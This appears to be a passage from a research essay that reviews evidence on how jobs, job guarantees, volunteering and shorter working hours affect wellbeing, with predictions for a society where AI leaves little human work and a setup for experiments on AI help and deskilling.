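Giving up one week's pay after eight paid weeks is easier than working unpaid for a year. Some workers may also have hoped that the organization would hire them again, although it had told them it would not. To test for this, the researchers gave a random half of the participants a certificate they could show to employers. Workers who got one felt no better than workers who did not, which suggests that hopes of future work did not cause the gains. But the researchers acknowledge that certificates may not mean much in a camp with few employers.

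The comparison with cash also has a weakness. Interviewers described all three groups to everyone and showed people the random draw, so those who drew the cash knew that others had been given a job. Their disappointment may have cancelled out some of the benefit of the money.

### Why the job helped

Hussam and colleagues found the best evidence for an effect within the family. They asked participants to rank their own value to their family on a scale where the person who brings the most value is a 10. Workers ranked themselves 0.11 SD higher, and cash recipients ranked themselves 0.06 SD lower, though the drop could be due to chance. The gap between the two groups came almost entirely from men, who ranked themselves higher when they had a job and lower when they received only cash. Women ranked themselves higher in both cases.

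Depression followed the same pattern. Men's symptoms fell a good deal with a job and rose slightly with cash, while women's fell modestly with either. The research network J-PAL cautions in its summary, *The Impact of Employment and Cash Transfers on Psychosocial Wellbeing in Bangladesh*, that women may have gained as much from the cash as from the job. Men are the traditional breadwinners in this community, so cash may remind them of a role they have lost.

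The team found little sign of the other benefits that Jahoda expected:

- Workers had about half a conversation more each day than cash recipients, and the extra conversations took place on their days off.
- They ranked themselves a little higher in their community, but this largely disappeared once the team allowed for their rank in the family. Working for the community's benefit, or being seen to work, therefore probably mattered little.
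- Some workers received a calendar marking their working days and others learned their schedule week by week. The calendar made no difference to wellbeing.
- People who had been idle for most of the day before the trial did not gain more than others.

These tests are weaker than the comparison between the job and the cash. The calendar gave some workers more notice, but all of them had a schedule, so the test could not measure the effect of having one. The time records are also doubtful, because workers did not report spending noticeably less time on anything else even though the job took two and a half hours. So Jahoda may still be right about time structure. The finding about the family is easier to reconcile with the pooled surveys by Paul and colleagues, in which status mattered far more than social contact or activity.

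Each worker's days off varied from week to week, so the team could compare how the same person felt soon after working and several days later. Wellbeing fell by about 0.1 SD with each extra day since the person had last worked, so being able to say "I have a job" was not enough to maintain it. The researchers note that the refugees could have organized a similar activity for themselves at any time but had not, as Jahoda would have expected. Deci and Ryan would point out that most of the workers chose to continue without pay, so they were no longer doing it for the reward.

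The researchers describe the trial as a proof of concept and warn against applying its results to other places or kinds of work. The refugees were socially conservative, displaced by force and had hardly any other work. The job was part-time and clerical, with a kind employer. World Bank economist Kathleen Beegle calls the researchers "over-cautious" in the bank's *Valuing work and the nonmonetary, psychosocial value of employment*. But she too notes that public works in poor countries usually mean heavy labour, such as repairing roads and dams, often far from home.

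Their caution seems right for our purposes. A retired teacher with a pension, a garden and a choir can be useful to other people in many ways without a job. The refugees had little money, few ways to fill the day and no clear future. For people in that position, the trial supports offering paid work rather than cash alone. It does not support requiring people to work for their benefits, because all the participants had volunteered.

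### The job guarantee in Marienthal

Ninety years after the original study of unemployment in Marienthal, the settlement became the site of an experiment in offering work. It is now part of the municipality of Gramatneusiedl, which has a labour force of about 4,000. In October 2020, the public employment service of Lower Austria began offering a job to every resident who had been unemployed for at least nine months. This was a job guarantee, a public offer of paid work to everyone in a defined group who wants it.

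Participants trained for about eight weeks and then took a subsidized job with an ordinary employer or, in most cases, a job with a new social enterprise. They earned at least the minimum wage set by collective agreement. People at the enterprise renovated furniture, looked after public gardens and helped elderly residents, and some proposed projects of their own. The organizers fitted the jobs to people's health and family duties. People could turn down a job without losing their benefits, but nobody did.

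Kasy and Lehner helped to design the programme so that they could evaluate it (*Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*, 2025). They matched the first 62 participants in pairs that were similar in characteristics such as age, education and time out of work. One member of each pair, chosen at random, started four months before the other. Because the second group was still waiting while the first was at work, any difference between them was likely to come from the job.

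The first group had higher incomes and more financial security. They also scored much better on all five of Jahoda's latent functions. Kasy and Lehner put every outcome on a scale from 0 to 1 and found main effects of about 0.1 to 0.65, with standard errors of only 0.02 to 0.03. *Universal Job Guarantee Boosts Wellbeing* (Lehner and Kasy, 2025) reports that participants felt more valued and had more people they could rely on. As the researchers expected, the job did little or nothing for physical health and did not change people's trust or attitudes to risk. This makes it less likely that participants simply gave flattering answers to every question.

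The waiting group was an imperfect comparison because its members knew they would soon have a job. Kasy and Lehner therefore also interviewed long-term unemployed people in three similar towns without a job guarantee. Participants' gains in status and self-rated wellbeing were somewhat larger when compared with these people than with the waiting group, which suggests that people in the waiting group already felt better before they started work. Studies of job loss found the reverse, with wellbeing falling while people waited for their jobs to end. The gains largely lasted a year later, but that finding depends on the comparison between towns, to which nobody was randomly assigned.

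Economists worry that a job guarantee will take work away from other people or encourage people to stay unemployed until they qualify. Kasy and Lehner compared Gramatneusiedl with a weighted average of similar towns whose unemployment had followed the same path for ten years. Long-term unemployment in Gramatneusiedl almost disappeared, while short-term unemployment did not rise. If every guaranteed job had displaced an ordinary one, about 60 more people would have been short-term unemployed, enough for the method to detect. Newly unemployed people also found work faster than in the comparison towns.

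The estimated cost has changed between versions. In 2025, Kasy and Lehner reported that the rise in the employment service's spending equalled the rise in participants' incomes. *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (2026), the version accepted by a journal, puts the cost at €237 a month for each participant and the gain in income at €102. The programme's value therefore depends largely on how much its other benefits are worth. The small gain in income is also unlikely to explain, on its own, such large changes in how people spent their time and how valued they felt.

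The evidence comes from a few dozen people in one small town during the Covid-19 pandemic. They had long been out of work, the group in which Gedikli and colleagues found the widest gaps in wellbeing. Their jobs were tailor-made and social workers helped them, which a national scheme might not be able to provide. The gain in status may also depend on living in a town where most people have jobs and respect those who do. Ahammer, Halla and colleagues (2026), in *Reintegrating Older Long-Term Unemployed Workers*, studied a larger, temporary job guarantee in Austria. They also found no displacement of other workers, but no measurable short-term effect on health.

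In *Welfare for the 21st century* (Economics for Inclusive Prosperity, 2026), Kasy and Lehner argue that a job guarantee and a basic income suit different people. They think a basic income should be available to everyone because it gives people security and autonomy. It does not provide company, routine or recognition, so they would also offer jobs to long-term unemployed people, who most often lack these things. This is a sensible reading of their job guarantee trial in Marienthal and the German basic-income study, which Kasy also worked on. But the participants in Germany were mostly in work, while those in Marienthal had been unemployed for many months, and nobody has offered both policies to the same people. The Austrian government has announced €50 million to extend the job guarantee.

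### Useful roles without pay

If machines did the necessary work, a government could still pay people to be useful, but it might not need to. Retired people already do a lot of useful work unpaid. The closest thing to a test is Experience Corps, an American programme that places people aged 60 and over in primary schools, where they help children with reading, library visits and behaviour for about 15 hours a week throughout the school year.

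*A Social Model for Health Promotion for an Aging Population* (Linda Fried and colleagues, 2004) reports a trial that randomly assigned 128 older people in Baltimore to join the programme or wait for a place. After four to eight months, the volunteers were more active than the people on the waiting list and had more people they could turn to for help. A larger Baltimore trial followed 702 people for two years. *The Baltimore Experience Corps Trial* (Tara Gruenewald and colleagues, 2016) reports that volunteers felt more strongly than the control group that they were contributing to the next generation. This difference appeared within four months and was still there after two years.

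Feeling useful to the next generation is close to having a sense of purpose, so the trial suggests that people can get some of what Jahoda attributed to jobs from an unpaid role. But the role resembled a job in most other ways. A school expected the volunteers on certain days, trained them, put them in teams and gave them work that teachers had no time for. They received a small allowance towards their expenses. Most volunteers were Black women with pensions or other support, and the programme attracted people who liked the idea of helping in schools, so we can't assume that it would suit a 35-year-old man who lost his job when a warehouse closed.

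Volunteers in general are happier and live longer than other people, but it is hard to know whether volunteering is the cause. Caroline Jenkinson and colleagues pooled the research in *Is volunteering a public health intervention?* (2013). Studies that followed people over time linked volunteering to less depression, higher life satisfaction and a lower risk of death, but experiments did not confirm these benefits. Healthy, sociable people are more likely to volunteer, which would explain the difference. The experiments were also mostly small and short, and many tested much lighter commitments than Experience Corps.

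None of these trials included a group doing the same job for a wage, so we don't know how much pay adds to the feeling of being useful. In the refugee camp, more than half the workers chose to work a week unpaid over receiving 200 taka, but they had already done the job for pay. According to J-PAL, the same researchers are now testing volunteering directly in the camps.

The evidence therefore best supports governments offering civic roles that are demanding. Volunteers probably gain more from an institution that needs them on Tuesday morning, and where staff notice if they are absent, than from a website listing good causes. Such roles also cost money, because schools and hospitals must pay people to organize, train and supervise the volunteers.

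### How little paid work is enough

The refugees worked about seven and a half hours a week. That would be a very small job in a rich country, where most research compares full-time workers with people who have no job. *A shorter working week for everyone* (2019), by Daiga Kamerāde and colleagues, also covers jobs with hours between these extremes. It examines how mental health and life satisfaction changed as people moved into jobs with different hours. The data come from a British panel study that interviewed more than 71,000 people of working age between 2009 and 2018.

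Most of the benefit appeared with the first eight hours of work a week. People who moved from unemployment or from looking after the home into a job of eight hours a week or less became about 30% less likely to have mental health problems. Longer hours brought no clear further gain, and the researchers found no number of hours at which wellbeing was highest. Men's life satisfaction rose with up to eight hours of work, while women's did not clearly rise until about 20.

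If this is right, the harm of unemployment comes from having no job at all, and a job for one day a week would prevent most of it. That would make it much easier to share a shrinking amount of work, since one 40-hour job could be split into five eight-hour jobs. The five workers would need other income, because none could live on a fifth of a wage.

People in the study were not randomly assigned to eight hours of work. Those who take very short jobs may be recovering from an illness, have a partner with a good income or want something that fits round their studies. Better health may also have enabled some people to take on a few hours of work. In addition, people with eight-hour jobs get their colleagues, training and legal rights from a labour market built around full-time work. An employer whose staff all worked one day a week or less might offer much less company and fewer chances to learn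 skills.

The refugee trial makes the result more plausible because it assigned jobs at random, and a similar number of hours improved mental health. Together, the two studies are a reason to spread limited work among many people, even if each gets only a little, as long as most of their income comes from another source.

### Four-day weeks at full pay

Most employees work far more than eight hours a week, and the question for them is whether working less would make them better off. The best-known evidence comes from companies that gave their staff a four-day week for six months without cutting pay. *Work Time Reduction via a 4-Day Workweek Finds Improvements in Workers’ Well-Being*, by Fan, Schor and colleagues, covers 2,896 employees in 141 organizations in Australia, Canada, Ireland, New Zealand, Britain and the United States. Before the trial, the companies spent some time reorganizing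 their work, for example to make it more efficient.

After six months, employees reported less burnout, more job satisfaction, and better mental and physical health. Staff in 12 companies that kept their usual hours showed no such pattern, according to Common Dreams' *Largest Trial Yet Finds Four-Day Workweek Boosts Worker Well-Being*. Average hours fell by about five a week rather than a full day, and people whose hours fell furthest gained the most. Stress also fell, although the team had wondered whether people would rush to finish the same work in less time and feel worse, Fan told Scientific American in *The Biggest Trial Yet Confirms Four-Day Workweek Makes Employees Happier*.

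To explain the gains, the team checked what else had changed. Employees slept better, were less tired and felt more able to do their jobs. Dolan (2025), in *Large-scale trial finds four-day workweek improves employee well-being and physical health*, reports that better sleep and a stronger sense of being able to do the work accounted for much of the benefit. In Deci and Ryan's terms, feeling more able to do the work is a gain in competence, and here it came from working less. But people answered all these questions in the same surveys, so those who felt better in general may have given better answers to every one.

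The companies were not assigned at random but volunteered through 4 Day Week Global, an organization that campaigns for shorter hours. The researchers thank it and other campaigners as partners in an earlier draft, *Does work time reduction improve workers' well-being?* (2023). According to HealthDay, they acknowledge as a limitation that managers who join such a trial probably already care about their staff's wellbeing. The reorganization alone might also have made employees happier, because fewer pointless meetings would be welcome in a five-day week too. Employees also had a good reason to give favourable answers, since they wanted to keep the extra day off.

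*What Did the Four-Day Week Trials Actually Measure?* (2026), a review of the published paper by the company Soon, reports that burnout fell by 0.44 points on a scale from 1 to 5, and barely changed among the 285 employees in the control companies. It also reports that Fan and colleagues think their estimate is probably too high. It is believable that shorter hours reduced burnout, because the people whose hours fell most improved most. The effect could be much smaller in a randomized trial with reluctant employers.

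These companies also expected to get as much done as before. A four-day week of this kind shares the gains from efficiency among existing staff but does not create jobs for anyone else. If an accounting firm adopts AI and gets its work done in four days, it can give its staff the fifth day off or dismiss a fifth of them. The trials support giving staff the day off, at least for the sake of those who would otherwise lose their jobs and probably for those who would have stayed.

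### Shorter hours by law

A national law covers willing and unwilling employers alike, so studies of these laws avoid the main problem of the company trials. They also have an advantage over lotteries because many people get more free time at once and can spend it together. Researchers compare workers whose hours the law reduced with workers it did not affect, before and after the change.

Anthony Lepinteur used this method in *The shorter workweek and worker wellbeing* (2019). Portugal cut its standard week from 44 hours to 40 in 1996, and France cut its own from 39 to 35 a few years later. In both countries, the affected workers became more satisfied with their jobs and leisure.

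Results from East Asia are less clear. Starting with large employers in 2004, South Korea reduced its standard week from 44 hours to 40. Robert Rudolf followed Korean families in *Work Shorter, Be Happier?* (2014) and found that people were more satisfied with their hours but not with their jobs or their lives as a whole. He suspected that employers had asked for the same output in less time. But in *Does labor legislation benefit workers?* (2017), Daniel Hamermesh and colleagues found that life satisfaction seemed to rise among the Japanese and Korean workers most affected by shorter legal hours, though they were cautious about this result.

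Rudolf's findings may differ from those of the four-day-week trials because of how the hours were cut. Companies in the trials planned the change with their staff and dropped tasks that were not worth doing. A law only changes the number of hours, and an employer may respond by speeding up the work. Deci and Ryan's theory would predict that involving staff matters, because people who help decide how to work less also gain autonomy.

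Legal cuts to working hours have done less for people without jobs. Marcello Estevão and Filipa Sá found in *The 35-hour workweek in France* (2008) that the French law left total employment unchanged and made more workers change jobs, as companies let go of people who had become more expensive. Shorter hours do not automatically create jobs, since a company that loses four hours of a worker's time each week may find it cheaper to reorganize than to hire.

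A government that wants to share out work would therefore need to do more than shorten the standard week, for instance by subsidizing new jobs with short hours. It would also go well beyond these laws, which took four hours off a week of about 40. No country has yet tried a standard week of one or two days.

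## Predictions for a society that needs little human work

Writers make predictions about a society that needs little human work by looking at people who have already lost necessary work, such as the unemployed, pensioners or housewives with their first washing machines. They argue that everyone else would fare much as these people did. Much of their disagreement comes from which group they choose.

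### The argument from unemployment

In *You don't want luxury unemployment*, Chris Said (2026) uses the experience of unemployed people to predict what life would be like with little necessary work. Said writes that unemployment lowers life satisfaction more than divorce does, and three times as much as bad health. He then challenges two common reassurances, that AI will make people too rich to miss their wages and that joblessness will stop being humiliating once everyone shares it.

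Said argues that money is not the main problem, citing the Winkelmanns' finding that lower income explains little of the harm of unemployment and a 1994 study by Andrew Clark. In Clark's data, unemployment raised the rate of poor wellbeing by 77% among people with little education and by 100% among highly educated people. If money were the main problem, professionals should suffer less, because they usually have more savings.

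Neither finding settles the matter. The Winkelmanns' method gives only a lower limit for the part played by money, and Clark's percentages are increases relative to each group's starting point, which may differ. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of employed people with little education have poor wellbeing, compared with 15% of employed graduates. Applying Clark's percentages would give rates of about 35% and 30% among the unemployed, a rise of 15 points in both groups. Savings would not have protected the graduates, but the graduates would not have suffered more than the less educated group.

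On humiliation, Said points out that people who stop working by choice, and whom nobody has rejected, still lose 64% as much life satisfaction as people who stop against their will. Even at face value, this means the loss is over a third smaller when people choose to stop. The remaining loss need not come from the lack of work. Someone who resigns at 45 still lives among people who expect them to have a job at that age. Quitters usually give up their pay too, and some leave because they are ill or have a parent to look after.

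Pensioners are a better test, because nobody expects them to work. German employees were as satisfied after retiring as before, Americans who retired on a pension gained a sense of purpose, and unemployed men in Europe became less depressed once people their age could retire. These results, and Clark's later finding that unemployment hurts less where it is common, suggest that social norms cause more of the harm than Said allows. But nearly all these pensioners had decades of work behind them, so Said's pessimism is more plausible for a 35-year-old programmer than for a 62-year-old one.

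For *What is Work For?* (2026), Julian Jacobs surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India, and asked workers how large a guaranteed income would persuade them to leave their jobs. A majority would leave for an income equal to their current salary, but 20% would stay even if offered 120% of it. That share was about the same among people on low incomes (21%) and high incomes (22%), so well-paid professionals aren't the only people who would miss their jobs. Jacobs also sorted workers by what they mainly valued in their work and asked how they would spend their time if they lost the job but kept the income.

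| Main thing valued in the job | Share of workers | What most would do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose, learning or contributing | 33% | Volunteering or caring for others (57%) |
| Pay and benefits | 26% | Leisure or travel (79%) |
| Company and belonging | 23% | Volunteering or caring for others (51%) |
| Recognition and prestige | 17% | Another job or a business of their own (55%) |

People who mainly valued prestige said they would leave their jobs for the least money, a median of 60% of their salary. Jacobs suggests that they expect to win recognition elsewhere, perhaps more freely than in their current job. That plan would fail if machines had taken most other jobs. Answers about an imaginary offer are also weak evidence of what people would do. Most lottery winners keep working, although few have won enough to replace a salary for life.

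### Rising incomes and missing roles

In *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World*, the economist Betsey Stevenson separates the question of whether the income from AI would make people happier from the question of how they would find meaning without work. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that outperforms people at intellectual tasks in general.) Stevenson is encouraging about income. Life satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income, both within and between countries, so each doubling of income adds about the same amount. Stevenson finds no clear level at which the gains stop.

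Because life satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income, it matters a lot who receives the gains from AI. Suppose AI added $100,000 a year to a household's income. A household that started on $20,000 would have six times as much as before, and log(6) is about 1.8. For a household that started on $200,000, the gain would be log(1.5), or about 0.4. The same money would raise life satisfaction more than four times as much in the poorer household. Poorer households may also wait a long time for the money. Between about 1760 and 1840, output per head in Britain grew while wages barely rose. Stevenson points out that a typical person born as the new machines took off had finished working before people like them saw any gain.

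Meaning does not follow income in this way. In surveys of 132 countries, people in poor countries were more likely than people in rich ones to say their lives had an important purpose or meaning. Shigehiro Oishi and Ed Diener found that the difference disappeared after they accounted for religious belief. Since 2024 the Japanese government has asked people to rate their *ikigai*, or what makes life worth living, from 0 to 10. Richer people report slightly more *ikigai*, but it is much more closely linked to volunteering and taking part in the community.

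Stevenson concludes that a rich society cannot count on money to protect its sense of purpose, and the data support that. The data also link higher income to greater wellbeing, but the rich countries compared are full of people with jobs, so this link describes what happens when workers earn more. It might not hold in a country that lived on what its machines produced.

Stevenson uses 20th-century housewives as a case of losing necessary work without losing a wage, because appliances took over much of what they had to do. The appliances saved little time at first because people came to expect whiter laundry and more elaborate meals. American mothers in 1965 still did 32 hours of housework a week, more than mothers and fathers together did by 2011. But the work had become less necessary, and many women felt that it no longer served a purpose. Betty Friedan called this "the problem that has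 no name" in 1963. She recommended that women keep using appliances such as the vacuum cleaner and find other roles in education, civic life and paid work.

Many men went through something similar when physical strength lost its value in the labour market, but Stevenson thinks they coped worse. Men who lost steady jobs often also withdrew from their roles as partners, fathers and neighbours. She therefore thinks AI will lead to a good outcome only if people who lose their jobs keep their remaining roles and others honour them for it.

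The history is less reassuring than that condition suggests. Housewives escaped partly by taking paid jobs, and a society that needs little work could not offer that way out. The share of American women in the labour force rose from under a third to 60% by the end of the century. Other roles may also depend on having a job. In the refugee trial, it was mainly men who felt more valuable to their families with a job than with the same money in cash. A man who sees feeding his children as the main part of being a father will find it hard to separate that role from his job.

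New roles did not make women happier on average either. Marinescu notes that life satisfaction fell among both working mothers and mothers at home, even as women's economic position improved. Marinescu suspects a new norm, under which a woman should have both a successful career and a successful family. If so, people can become less satisfied even as their incomes and choices grow, because others expect more of them. A society without jobs could develop a similar norm, under which everyone feels they ought to paint, volunteer and raise exceptional children.

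### Acts that make no difference

Marinescu thinks that if AI greatly raised productivity, governments could replace lost wages fairly easily, but not lost meaning. One practical reason is that wages push people towards things that others find useful, and nothing comparable would push them towards their *ikigai*. Marinescu does not expect most jobs to disappear soon, since in-person work such as nursing or plumbing is still expensive to automate.

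The philosopher John Danaher describes a "severance problem" in *Automation and Utopia* (2019). People get a sense of achievement from seeing that their actions cause results, and automation cuts that connection. A related difficulty, the agency problem, is that people lose opportunities to do something of value for others. A woman who drives her elderly neighbour to hospital gets a sense of achievement and does something of value for someone else. If a self-driving taxi would have come in three minutes, driving the neighbour is still kind, but the neighbour no longer needs the lift.

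Marinescu answers that attitude matters more than the task. Her example is Hirayama, the hero of Wim Wenders's film *Perfect Days*, who cleans public toilets in Tokyo with great care and is content. But the toilets are dirty and somebody has to clean them, so his actions do bring about the result. The film doesn't show whether he would be as content cleaning toilets that a machine had cleaned an hour earlier. Marinescu also mentions Albert Camus's Sisyphus, who accepts that his boulder will always roll back down. That example does fit, but few people would want to spend their retirement that way.

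*Will Life Be Worth Living in a World Without Work?*, an earlier article by Danaher, gives reasons to welcome the end of paid work and identifies the threat as technologies that spread beyond the economy. On this view, people could live well without jobs if their remaining activities still needed them. The trials of useful roles meet that condition. The older volunteers in Baltimore schools did things teachers had no time for, and the refugees believed aid organizations needed their records. Neither trial can show whether people would feel as useful if they knew a machine could do the same job.

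### How an unused machine can change a job

The economist Joshua Gans (2026) models that situation in *Replaceable but Employed*. Besides pay, workers in the model value producing something useful and knowing that it depends on their own contribution. A credible machine alternative weakens the second satisfaction even if the employer never uses the machine, because the work would get done without the worker.

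This affects pay because satisfaction is part of what attracts people to a job. If the job becomes less satisfying, an employer has to pay more to keep the same person. If wages don't rise enough to make up for the lost satisfaction, workers are left worse off. Either way, the machine becomes more attractive to the employer, because workers have become more expensive or less willing to do the job.

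This example uses invented numbers, in thousands of dollars a year, and is simpler than the model. A translator produces work worth 60 to a firm. She could get a total of 50, in pay and satisfaction, from another job. She values being useful at 4 and knowing that the work depends on her at 6, so the firm can keep her by paying 40. Then a developer publicly demonstrates a translation machine, and she loses the 6 she got from knowing that the work depended on her. The example assumes that wages adjust fully.

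| | Before the demonstration | After the demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Translator's satisfaction | 10 | 4 |
| Wage needed to keep her | 40 | 46 |
| Firm's profit if it employs her | 20 | 14 |
| Highest fee the firm would pay for the machine | 3 | 9 |

The last row assumes that the machine would earn the firm 23 before the developer's fee. Before the demonstration, the firm compares that 23 with the 20 it earns now and would pay at most 3. Afterwards it compares 23 with 14 and would pay up to 9. If the machine costs its developer 5 a year, the developer would lose 2 by selling it without the demonstration and makes 4 with it. The translator goes to another job worth 50, as before. The firm's profit falls by 6, from 20 to 14, while the developer gains 4, so the three together are 2 worse off.

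Gans calls this a "meaning externality", a loss that the developer causes others but does not bear. In the model, a better machine improves the output, whereas publicity alone only makes doing the work oneself less satisfying. If the machine were so poor that it earned the firm less than 14, the translator would keep her job. But if her wage rose only halfway, to 43, she would be worse off by 3, so automation can harm people who never lose their jobs.

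In the example, the translator can move to other employers whose jobs have not changed. If machines could do those jobs too, her alternatives would also be worth 6 less, so she would stay for 40 and bear the whole loss. Gans's mechanism would therefore probably hurt workers most when AI improves everywhere at once.

The prediction depends on how large the 6 really is. In *When AI Does the Work*, Nikolova, Milanova and Wang (2026) kept a piece of creative work the same and varied whether AI got the credit for it. Crediting AI made the task seem modestly less meaningful, and people were 13% less likely to contribute a slogan of their own. This supports the idea that people care about whose contribution counts. But writing a slogan is very different from having a career, and the experiment tested work credited to AI, whereas in Gans's model the machine only has to exist to have its effect.

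### Meaning outside work

Many philosophers reply that people can find the benefits of a job elsewhere. Danaher argues that people already find excellence, company and status in hobbies and voluntary work, and would do so more often if they had the time. Mark Coeckelbergh mocks the idea that jobs are valuable for their own sake, arguing that if they were, we should smoke more to create work for doctors.

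Lucas Scripter (2026), in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, accepts that other sources of meaning exist but denies that they make up for the loss of work, because people's histories shape what is meaningful to them. A fifty-year-old violinist who can no longer find an orchestra may join a walking club and enjoy it, but she can't use her thirty years of training there. Scripter is concerned mainly with the transition, when AI has taken some people's roles and others still have theirs. He calls losses that come quickly and to many people at once "meaning whacks" and "meaning wipes".

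The survey evidence partly supports this. British men who said their profession was important to their identity lost far more life satisfaction on becoming unemployed than men who said it was not. But long-term unemployed Germans recovered some satisfaction as soon as they counted as retired. People can evidently replace an identity formed over decades when society offers another, but it doesn't yet offer a respected one to healthy forty-year-olds whose work isn't needed.

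The harm of a transition also depends on its speed, which *Too fast to adjust* (2026) examines with an economic model. If about 2.6% of the workforce can adjust each year, faster adoption of AI has to bring a gain of about 7.2% to break even. This break-even gain falls to 3.8% if AI eventually automates 25% of work instead of 35%, and rises to 9.9% if it automates 45%. It also depends heavily on the value of not working. The main version of the model counts only 42% of the loss when people leave work, because it assumes that the value of their time outside work offsets the other 58%. That offset is too large if people lose their sense of purpose when they leave, as Scripter expects.

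The economist Daniel Susskind shares the worry but is more hopeful that people can adapt. According to Scripter, he expects machines to take over tasks gradually until there are more people than roles for them, and warns that this will hollow out "the sense of purpose in many people's lives" as well as the labour market. But Scripter also counts him among those who think people can find the benefits of work in other activities. Susskind returned to the subject in *Work and meaning in the age of AI* (2023). His worry and his hope are compatible, since people may be able to find new sources of meaning but still need years and a good deal of help to do it.

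In his July talk *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, Tyler Cowen (2026) predicts that we will be "drenched in meaning", to the point of exhaustion, rather than idle and looking for something to do, because people will have to rebuild every institution around AI. The United States took 40 years to make good use of electricity. Cowen expects AI to spread faster, but doubts that it can do so in a year or two. He expects many jobs in gathering data for AI systems and running experiments, and no mass unemployment. He also expects more leisure, but later in life, after years of intense work.

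If Cowen is right, the evidence on retirement is the most relevant, because an AI economy would lengthen a stage of life that people already handle fairly well. But his evidence comes largely from people like himself. AI has made him and the staff of AI companies busier, and they have the skills and invitations to fill their time. Cowen also predicts that ambitious professionals who follow the rules, such as London lawyers and consultants, will do much worse, with two-thirds of them "toast" within 25 years, though he thinks they will find lesser jobs and be fine. Studies of job loss suggest that some of them will not be fine, since people often miss the status of a job as well as the pay.

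In *Life Matters*, a newspaper column from June, the economist Carl Benedikt Frey (2026) doubts that people will find meaning automatically. He points out that a machine can make someone feel useless just by being adequate and cheaper. AI companions may also draw people away from friendships that demand more of them, and a life without difficulty may lack the effort that gives people much of their sense of purpose.

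People still play chess long after computers surpassed them, so it is the standard counterexample to the worry that automation removes meaning. Frey accepts the example but argues that it doesn't generalize, because chess was always a game, with clubs and amateurs, whereas nobody did back-office accounting for fun. Meaning should survive in activities that are social and have a tradition of amateur practice, but it is at risk where it came from professional prestige or economic need.

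Frey proposes "meaning infrastructure", institutions in which people find roles and recognition. He does not expect free time alone to produce them. Preindustrial villages had close communities partly because people could not leave, and in wealthy Sweden life satisfaction is high but many people live alone. In Frey's institutions, people who turn up reliably would earn a say, and those who mentor others would earn status. The Baltimore school programme provided something close to this. Frey's proposal fits the trials better than the hope that people will manage alone, since the refugees had never organized a similar activity for themselves.

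### What no earlier case contains

The people in all this research stopped working while most others carried on. *After Work, We'll Have Each Other* (Collier, 2026) draws lessons about life without necessary work from 18th-century aristocrats, but they too lived among people who worked, since their tenants and servants did the work for them. If nearly everyone stopped at once, the shame would probably ease and friends would be free at the same times. But income would feel less secure. Pensioners rely on an entitlement that millions of voters have earned and will defend, while households living on the proceeds of AI would depend on whoever owned or taxed the machines. Much of the misery of unemployment is worry about the future, so even a generous income might bring back a good part of that misery if people did not trust it to last.

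The machines would also be better at the work, whereas a bricklayer who retires today knows that builders still need bricklayers. Competence in Deci and Ryan's sense does not require being the best, so a person could still enjoy laying a wall that a robot would lay faster. Being needed is harder to preserve. If AI tutors taught reading better than volunteers, a school might keep its volunteers for companionship, but they would know that the children could learn without them.

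Some people would never be hired for the work that AI takes over. Scripter cites Stanford research that found signs of AI displacing workers in entry-level jobs, and a 2025 warning from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that AI could automate about half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. An employer who needs fewer juniors can stop recruiting them without laying anyone off, so the people affected would not appear in any count of layoffs.

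The main methods in this field are poorly suited to studying people who have never been hired. Panel studies need an earlier year in work for comparison, and the pension-age studies and recent trials of guaranteed income mostly cover people who have had jobs. The evidence on joblessness early in life is worrying but mostly correlational. For example, the higher rate of suicide attempts among young unemployed people may partly reflect earlier illness. Clark and Lepinteur found deeper scars in retirees who had been unemployed repeatedly, so repeated failure to find work at the start of a career may do lasting harm.

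Scripter's argument is more hopeful for the young. People who have never had a career do not have to stop defining themselves by one, and a generation that grew up without careers might take pride in other things. Norms would have to change first, and the first people affected will reach adulthood before that happens, while parents and friends still ask what they do for a living.

Stevenson describes how the United States successfully moved teenagers out of work in the early 20th century. As farms needed fewer hands, it sent them to high school, which gave them a recognized place in society and new ways to earn respect. Families could afford this because productivity gains were widely shared. But teenagers also knew that high school led to better jobs. Keeping 25-year-olds in education would give them a timetable and classmates, but they would still want to know what they were training for.

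## Experiments on what AI help does to motivation and skill

AI can also take over part of a task from someone who keeps the job, like the driver who supervises a self-driving bus. Many people who use AI at work or school are in a milder version of this position. Researchers can run randomized experiments on them, but not on a whole society that needs little human work.

### What the hypothesis predicts

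Someone writing a report has to choose what to argue, get stuck, notice mistakes and try again. These steps are tiring, but they are how the writer improves and why the finished report feels like the writer's own. A task-maximizing AI, meaning one trained and judged only on whether the requested task gets done, will take over all of these steps if it can, because leaving any of them to the writer would delay the result.

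The hypothesis is that this kind of help improves people's output but weakens their autonomy and competence, two of the basic needs in Deci and Ryan's theory. It makes four predictions that an experiment can test:

- People produce better or faster work while they have the AI.
- Without the AI, they later do worse than people who practised without it, which researchers call deskilling.
- They feel less capable and less in charge of their work.
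- These losses are smaller with an assistant that leaves the choosing and struggling to the user.

The hypothesis would fail if people who had used a task-maximizing AI for months could work as well alone as people who had never used one, and felt just as capable and in charge. If an assistant that left the hard steps to the user caused equally large losses, the hypothesis would be wrong about why the harm occurs. A decline in one skill would not be enough to confirm the hypothesis, since people may use the time they save to get better at something else.

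Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, explain the worry by comparing AI with a mentor. A mentor whose student keeps coming back for solutions to coding problems will eventually notice that the student isn't learning and say so. They argue that today's assistants instead give instant, complete answers every time, whatever the long-run effect on the person.

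### A precedent in a nursing home

Help from people can have this effect too. In 1982 Jerry Avorn and Ellen Langer published a trial with 72 nursing-home residents, whose average age was 78. They suspected that some of the disability common in such homes came from the way people lived there, rather than from illness or ageing.

They randomly divided the residents into three groups and tested everyone on a simple jigsaw puzzle. Over four training sessions, one group received a lot of help with the puzzle, while another received encouragement but very little help. The third group had no sessions. When everyone took the test again, the group that had received a lot of help did worse than the group that had been encouraged.

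The encouraged group had both more practice and more kind words, so the trial cannot separate their effects. It was also small and used a single puzzle. But it has the same basic design as the later experiments with AI, in which researchers give people help, withdraw it and then test what they can do alone. The trial also suggests that such harm is easy to overlook because the help is kind and saves time. When a nurse saves two minutes by buttoning a resident's cardigan, nobody tests whether the resident could still do it.

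### GPT-4 in mathematics classes

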